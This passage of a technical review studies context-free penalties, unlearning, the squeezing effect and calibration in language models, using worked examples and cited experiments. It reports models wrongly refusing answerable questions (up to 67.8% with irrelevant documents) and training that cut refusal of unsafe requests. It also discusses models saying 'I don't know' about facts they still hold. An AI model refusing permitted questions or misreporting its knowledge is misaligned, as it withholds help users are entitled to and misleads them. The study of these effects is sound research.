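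Makovska and Fletcher choose among them by multiplying the relative reduction in unwanted answers by the square of the share of undamaged answers. If unwanted answers fall by 75% but 30% of all answers are damaged, the score is 0.75 × 0.7², or about 0.37. A similar check would be useful for a context-free penalty, because a model that produces gibberish also has a very low closed-book score.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, trained GPT-2 Small and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the birthplaces of invented people, then tried to remove some of these facts. The goal was to cut accuracy on the removed facts to 15% or less without raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by more than 20% on ordinary sentences. Gradient ascent with a retain set never achieved this. By the time it had cut Qwen3's accuracy to 8%, perplexity had risen by 40%. NPO with a retain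 set succeeded in three of six runs.

With a context-free penalty, the usual loss should discourage gibberish on prompts that contain documents, but it does nothing directly for questions without them.

### Related facts and the limits of retain sets

A retain set is the standard remedy for damage to other knowledge, but it can miss some of that damage, as Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) show in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. The models also learned to answer about 80% of the questions about the other half, using information from the biographies.

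Krishnan and colleagues used gradient ascent to lower the probability of correct answers to questions about some people's employers. This is close to a context-free penalty, since the model was given only the question. The retain set contained employer questions about other people.

The smallest model's score on the targeted questions fell below 20%, while its score on the retain set never fell below 99%. But its score on questions about people in neither group fell by 25%. The model had seen the retained questions in its original training and could have memorised the answers, so a near-perfect score on them did not guarantee that it could still answer new questions.

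Part of the loss was in the model's ability to answer questions. When the researchers gave it the beginning of a biography instead of a question, its score for people in neither group fell by only 10%, so it still had much of the information.

They found a related pattern in OLMo-7B, a much larger model, when they suppressed real facts such as capital cities. Its written answers to unrelated questions became worse, but its scores on two short multiple-choice benchmarks did not. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss this kind of damage, which makes a result from Lee and colleagues less reassuring. On seven general benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, their Llama 3.1 models scored 68.4% after training with passages and 68.2% after training without them.

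In Kaleem's study, the effect spread from people whose birthplaces the models had learned to 48 people whom no model had encountered. After NPO with a retain set, the log-probability of the cities assigned to those 48 people was 10 to 17 lower than in a model that had never learned the targeted facts. A drop of 10 makes an answer about 22,000 times less likely. In GPT-2, the drop for the 48 people was about two thirds as large as the drop for the targeted people.

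The models had no knowledge of the strangers for the training to remove. But all the questions used the same wording and the same 12 cities, so the training seems to have made the models less likely to name those cities as birthplaces in general. The same effect could make a real model less likely to answer similar questions correctly.

A divergence limit protects somewhat more strictly than a retain set with the usual loss. It penalises the KL divergence between the new model's output distribution and the original's. If the original gives a correct answer a probability of 0.60, the usual loss pushes that probability towards 1, whereas the divergence is smallest when the whole distribution is unchanged. The divergence limit therefore also preserves the original model's uncertainty and mistakes.

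In the usual version, which *CALIBURN* describes, training computes this divergence only on prompts from the retain set, so it does not directly protect the model's answers to other questions. Extending it to the penalised questions would protect those answers too, but would work against the penalty.

The choice of retained questions therefore matters as much as the loss. For a context-free penalty, the retained questions should include some close to the penalised ones in wording and subject, and the evaluation should use other questions of the same kind. Li and colleagues' knowledge-aware fine-tuning retains the model's old answers to context-free questions, but a penalty can't retain them for the questions it targets.

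### Penalising only chosen facts

Another way to limit the damage is to penalise answers about fewer facts, such as those likely to go out of date. Training then doesn't directly push the model to forget the rest, though the penalty's effect can still spread to related facts.

How common a fact is also affects how hard it is to unlearn. Krishnan and colleagues repeated some biographies ten times as often as others. After they had pushed accuracy on questions about both groups below 20%, the model's completion rate was still 20 points higher for the frequent biographies. In OLMo-7B, facts that were common in the training text were also harder to unlearn than rare ones.

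A penalty that weights every fact equally may do the most damage to rare facts, which a model holds only weakly. Well-known facts are more likely to interfere with the model's use of a supplied passage, but they would be harder to suppress. Raising the weight enough to suppress them would also suppress more of the model's other knowledge.

Changing the training target could reduce the harm. When Krishnan and colleagues trained their models to answer "I don't know" instead of using gradient ascent, accuracy in completing the biographies never fell below 98%. The models stopped giving the answers to questions but kept the information. But they had not been trained on that phrase before and may have memorised it as a response, so a model that already uses it could behave differently.

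A model may also infer a penalised fact from others it retains. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that its summit has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They found that a forgotten fact can be recovered even from related facts in which the model has little confidence.

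A narrow penalty may leave the model able to work out the answer from other facts it knows. This is good for preserving general knowledge, but it is a weakness if the aim is to make the model depend on its documents. Preventing it would mean also penalising the facts about craters, which are useful for many questions unrelated to Mount Fuji.

### Facts that return after brief retraining

A fact may still be in a model's weights even when its closed-book score is low. Kaleem trained versions of the same models that had never learned the targeted birthplaces, and these gave the correct cities an average log-probability of −9.0 for GPT-2 and −11.4 for Qwen3. After NPO, the averages were −33 and −36 in two GPT-2 runs, and 23 to 46 below the never-taught level in Qwen3. Losing the facts would not explain why the correct cities scored so much lower than in models that had never learned them.

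Simple classifiers for reading the birthplaces from the models' internal states did little better after NPO than on a model that was never taught them. But when Kaleem briefly retrained the models on half of the forgotten people, their accuracy on the other half rose too. Qwen3's improvement was 0.70 to 0.84 on a scale where a never-taught model scores 0 and the model before unlearning scores 1. Something that made the facts easy to relearn had therefore survived NPO, although the classifiers did not detect it. Kaleem tested small models on one-word facts, and the effect may differ in larger models.

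If a context-free penalty works in the same way, an operator may be able to restore much of the lost knowledge without reteaching every fact. The penalty would also be fragile, because later fine-tuning on ordinary closed-book questions could bring back suppressed answers, including some that were not in the new data. The same retraining test could help show whether Uzunoglu and colleagues' models had lost knowledge or only stopped using it.

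## Distorted confidence and calibration

If a context-free penalty suppresses known facts as strongly as unlearning did in Kaleem's experiments, a low probability no longer means that the model doesn't know the answer. This matters because some systems use a model's confidence to decide whether to search for documents, show an answer or ask a person.

### Measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model computes, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can differ. Penalising correct answers given without context acts directly on the probabilities, but users usually see only the words.

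Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The table compares this ECE with those for the same ten answers at other confidence levels.

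| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 |

A model that always reports its overall accuracy, 0.6, as its confidence has an ECE of zero, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The Brier score is lowest for the last row, where the confidence matches the accuracy of each group. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so it is best to report the Brier score alongside it.

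Developers could easily miss a loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Why the usual loss rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a model has to answer "What sport is this?" with the image removed. Among all such questions, "tennis" is right 70% of the time, "baseball" 20% and "skiing" 10%. The model can't tell the questions apart, so it has to give the same probabilities every time. If answer i is right with probability q_i and the model gives it probability p_i, the average cross-entropy loss is

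−Σ q_i log p_i

The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when each predicted probability p_i equals the true probability q_i, because any other choice adds the KL divergence between q and p, which is positive whenever they differ. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, predicting them exactly gives an average loss of 0.80, while predicting 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 raises it to 0.97. Ordinary training therefore pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities.

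A context-free penalty has the opposite effect. If the penalty is P, its average is Σ q_i p_i, which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the answer with the smallest q_i. Here the model would be certain of "skiing", which is wrong 90% of the time. If the penalty is −log(1 − P), the average is lowest when the probabilities are 0 for "tennis", one third for "baseball" and two thirds for "skiing". If the penalty is log P, the average has no minimum, because it falls without limit as the probability of any one answer approaches zero.

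A divergence limit softens this. Suppose the original model is calibrated, and training minimises the average of P, multiplied by k, plus the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones:

k · Σ q_i p_i + Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The constant k is the strength of the penalty relative to the limit. The probabilities must sum to one, so at the minimum the slope with respect to each p_i must be the same. That slope is k q_i + log(p_i / q_i) + 1, which gives

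p_i ∝ q_i · exp(−k q_i)

The exponential reduces every answer's probability, with the largest reductions for the most likely answers. As an illustration, the table applies the formula to the sports question; it does not report experimental results.

| Strength k | Tennis | Baseball | Skiing | Favourite is right | Average cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 70% | 0.80 |
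| 2 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 70% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 20% | 1.64 |

At k = 2, the model still favours "tennis" but is underconfident, giving 44% to an answer that is right 70% of the time. "Baseball" overtakes "tennis" at a k of about 2.5. At k = 5, the model is overconfident, giving 47% to "baseball", which is right only 20% of the time.

The penalty distorts confidence most when the model is surest of the correct answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is correctly 99% sure of one, k = 5 reduces that probability to 42% and makes the wrong answer more likely. If the model is evenly split between them, the probabilities don't change, so its confidence after the penalty no longer distinguishes knowledge from guessing.

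The calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum and that the divergence limit covers the penalised questions, though the usual limit does not cover them. It applies only to inputs without context, because the usual loss still rewards calibrated probabilities when the image is present. In use, the distortion could appear whenever the model treats its context as missing, for example when a search returns nothing useful.

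### The squeezing effect

The formula describes the result of training that balances the penalty against a divergence limit. Without such a limit, the result depends on where each training step moves the probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, that probability goes mostly to the answer that is currently most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

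Because of the way logits become probabilities, one step on the log P penalty lowers the penalised answer's logit in proportion to 1 − P and raises every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability. Of these other answers, the most probable one gets the largest increase. The table shows one large step, with the logits adjusted directly, for a model choosing among four answers.

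| Answer | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalising D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A's probability rises by nine points. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which lose almost half their probability although they are not penalised. Penalising the most likely answer has a milder effect, with most of the lost probability going to the second most likely answer.

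This happens even without a neural network. Ren and Sutherland proved that the favourite must gain probability in a simple linear classifier, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in another. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) gives a short proof that the highest-ranked alternative's logit increases the most.

With a context-free penalty, the correct answer is often the most likely one at first, so lowering its probability raises that of the runner-up. If the penalty is log P, training keeps lowering the correct answer's probability even after it has become unlikely. From then on, this should concentrate probability on whichever wrong answer is most likely. A model that has stopped answering "three" to the World Cup question could become steadily more certain of "two".

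Minimising P itself should cause much less of this. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the increase in each alternative's logit is then also proportional to P, so it shrinks as P falls. In the example, the same step on D would raise A only from 80% to about 80.1%.

The choice of context-free input may also affect squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already gives low probability. Pairing a long description with an unrelated image can create easy negatives too.

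### Squeezing and likelihood displacement

Ren and Sutherland also proposed that squeezing causes likelihood displacement, where DPO makes even the preferred answer less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, and some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never". In a larger experiment, preference training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

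Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't fully explain this, because DPO also pushes the preferred answer up while pushing the rejected one down. They prove that in the linear model Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the representation of the prompt stays fixed, the upward push always outweighs the squeezing, so the preferred answer never becomes less likely. In their account, displacement occurs because the model represents the two answers similarly and training changes those representations.

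Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accepts that the two pushes cancel in a single step on a single token. But after the first word, the preferred and rejected answers continue from different text, so the cancellation is incomplete and squeezing can build up over a long answer. Ren tested this with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training only on preferred sequences made its predictions flatter, while adding an equal number of rejected ones made them more peaked. This shows that squeezing can survive paired training, but it doesn't show that squeezing causes most of the displacement in large models, and the cause is still in dispute. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same effect and traces both to directions in which the loss curves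 sharply.

The objection is weaker for a context-free penalty. DPO pushes some responses up and others down on the same prompt, whereas the penalty only pushes down on the context-free prompt, so nothing there directly opposes the squeezing.

Reinforcement learning also pushes down the likelihood of responses with below-average rewards. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, gave small models a single GRPO update on one mathematics problem at a time, resetting the model after each. On many problems, the correct responses became only slightly more likely, or became less likely. Removing the downward pushes often made the gains in likelihood several times larger. The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right and so shared many steps with the correct ones.

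Yet training a model without any downward pushes lowered its average score by 1.3%, so the pushes also help. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening the push only on the tokens that most harmed correct responses.

*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a loss of variety to squeezing. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily during GRPO training. The paper's method alternates GRPO with training on a sample of the model's own responses, favouring the less likely ones. On one set of competition problems, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 10 points, to 63.3%.

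Neither study measured calibration or removed context, so they are evidence only about what lowering a response's probability can do. PAPO is a closer match because its divergence term can make responses less likely when most of the image is masked. However, entropy rose in its collapsed models, whereas squeezing should lower it. This may be because PAPO lowers the probability of responses that are often likely even with the masked image, which at first spreads probability out, as penalising A does in the example.

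### Confidence when context is missing or unhelpful

No study seems to have measured the calibration of a language model trained with a context-free penalty. Studies of other models show how confidence behaves without such a penalty.

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked GPT-4o-mini questions about 400 SQuAD passages, cutting each passage short by different amounts. The model answered ten times under each condition, and the share of its most common answer served as its confidence. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% as the text disappeared, while confidence remained at 52%. The gap is partly a result of selection, because van Buuren chose questions that the model answered much better with the passage than without it. But confidence also fell more slowly than accuracy in the full sample.

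Entropy over the ten answers was a somewhat better guide to accuracy than confidence. With half of each passage left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for confidence. Entropy changes when the wrong answers are split among four different answers rather than two, while confidence depends only on how common the leading answer is.

Both measures failed on 41 questions where the model gave essentially the same wrong answer every time it had no passage. For example, AFC stands for American Football Conference in an article about the Super Bowl, but without the article the model kept answering "Asian Football Confederation". As with LLaMA's "two" World Cups, a context-free penalty would not correct this confident mistake, because it applies only to correct answers.

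Irrelevant documents can make a model's calibration worse than it is with no documents. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested models of about 7 billion parameters, using agreement among 16 sampled answers as confidence. On English questions, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant. On Chinese questions, tested with a different model, the first two scores were almost equal (0.250 and 0.261), and a relevant document again lowered the score, to 0.078.

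Those scores leave out refusals, which also changed. Of the questions that Zhou and colleagues had classed as ones Qwen2.5-7B could answer, the model refused none without documents and 35.5% with ten irrelevant documents. These documents were similar to the questions in wording and meaning, as bad search results often are. So even without a penalty, this model tended to refuse questions it could answer when its context was unhelpful. A context-free penalty that used unrelated passages would reinforce that tendency.

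### Uniform and "cannot answer" targets

A uniform target avoids false certainty. A model that gives each of the three sports a probability of one third and picks at random is right a third of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities no longer carry any information about which sport is correct. Its average loss is 1.10, worse than the honest model's 0.80 but much better than the 1.64 at k = 5.

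Training a model to say it cannot answer is more practical for open questions, but the effects depend on the training examples. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in several ways. In the table, "Wrongly refused" is the share of answerable questions that the model refused, and the Brier scores account for refusals.

| Training | Wrongly refused, no documents | Wrongly refused, irrelevant documents | Brier, no documents | Brier, irrelevant documents | Brier, one relevant document |
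|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 0.245 | 0.325 | 0.079 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, no documents | 10.5% | 67.8% | 0.191 | 0.408 | 0.127 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 0.226 | 0.216 | 0.164 |
| Correct answers, relevant documents | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 0.204 | 0.068 |

The training in the second row used "I don't know" only for questions the model had got wrong, yet when given irrelevant documents, the model then refused two thirds of the questions it could have answered. Training with irrelevant documents in the prompt reduced that problem, but the model then wrongly refused 17.1% of answerable questions even when it had a relevant document. Trust-Align's models also refused somewhat too often.

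The model in the last row, trained with no refusals and no penalty, had the best Brier scores. It never refused, so it also answered questions it should have declined, and its confidence was the only sign of which answers to distrust. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that ordinary training with relevant documents may improve calibration, whereas a penalty would be expected to harm it. Cohen and colleagues' knowledgeless models were also better calibrated without a penalty on correct answers.

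### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another remedy is to train the model to state how likely it is to be right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had Qwen3-4B write a confidence p after each answer. A right answer earns 2p − p², and a wrong one earns −p². If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward is

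2pq − p²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, p, equals the probability that the answer is right, q. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 1 earns 0.40 and stating 0.3 earns 0.33. The highest possible average reward is q², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct scheme. They gave the model a risk threshold t and rewarded a right answer with 1, "I don't know" with 0 and a wrong answer with −t/(1 − t). In theory, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. But the threshold had little effect, and the model refused too often, even at t = 0, where wrong answers are not penalised.

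Stated confidence worked better. After training on mathematics alone, the model's calibration error on short factual questions was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer of them correctly. Calibration therefore seems to be partly separate from factual knowledge.

A calibration reward conflicts with a context-free penalty if both apply to the same question, because the reward favours the most likely answer and the penalty suppresses it. They could coexist if the reward affected only the stated confidence. The penalised model in the sports example could then learn to answer "baseball" and say it is 20% sure. That answer would be calibrated, but less useful than "tennis" with 70% confidence.

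### Recalibration after training

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence without retraining it, using a set of questions with known answers. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, T. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them.

Temperature scaling can repair mild distortion. At k = 2, a temperature of about 0.26 restores the confidence in "tennis" to 0.70, although it leaves "baseball" at 0.26 instead of 0.20 and "skiing" at 0.04 instead of 0.10. At k = 5 it fails, because it never changes the order of the answers. "Baseball" remains the most probable of the three answers, so its probability can't fall below one third, although it is right only a fifth of the time.

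A more flexible method could learn to correct a reported 47% to 20%. But it couldn't recover the better answer, because at k = 5 the formula gives the same low probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time and one that is right about 2.4% of the time.

Recalibration would also need separate settings for questions with helpful, irrelevant and missing context, and a reliable way to tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues do this by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without documents. If the model seems able to answer by itself, their system uses the answer it gives without documents. Compared with a simple confidence cut-off, this reduced wrongful refusals from 46.2% to 17.6% and raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 72.9% for one of their fine-tuned models when the documents were irrelevant. The method depends on the model's confidence being accurate when it has no documents,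 so penalising correct answers given without context would undermine it.

### Whether "I don't know" is honest

Zhou and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" when they had failed to answer a question correctly, so the phrase fairly reflects what the model can do. Combining the phrase with a penalty on correct answers given without context would make it misleading, because the penalty acts most strongly on answers the model can recall. The model would learn to say it doesn't know the facts it knows best.

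A model's "I don't know" is false if the model still has the fact. Krishnan and colleagues' models learned to give this reply to questions about facts they had kept, so it came from a trained habit rather than a gap in knowledge. The reply would have been true if training had removed the facts.

In a system that is supposed to answer from documents, "I don't know" can reasonably be used to mean that the documents don't contain the answer, as long as users know this convention. Users who don't know it may conclude that the model has no relevant knowledge, and stop asking or trust a worse source.

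Wu and colleagues' definition of calibrated behaviour can be used as a practical test. At a threshold of t, the model should have been able to answer correctly fewer than a fraction t of the questions it refused. A model that mostly refuses questions it could answer correctly 95% of the time would fail at a threshold of 0.9, even if it now assigned those answers low probabilities.

Different wording avoids much of the difficulty. "The document does not give the answer" is true whenever the passage lacks the fact, regardless of what the model remembers. The user also learns what is missing, and the model can still answer from memory if asked.
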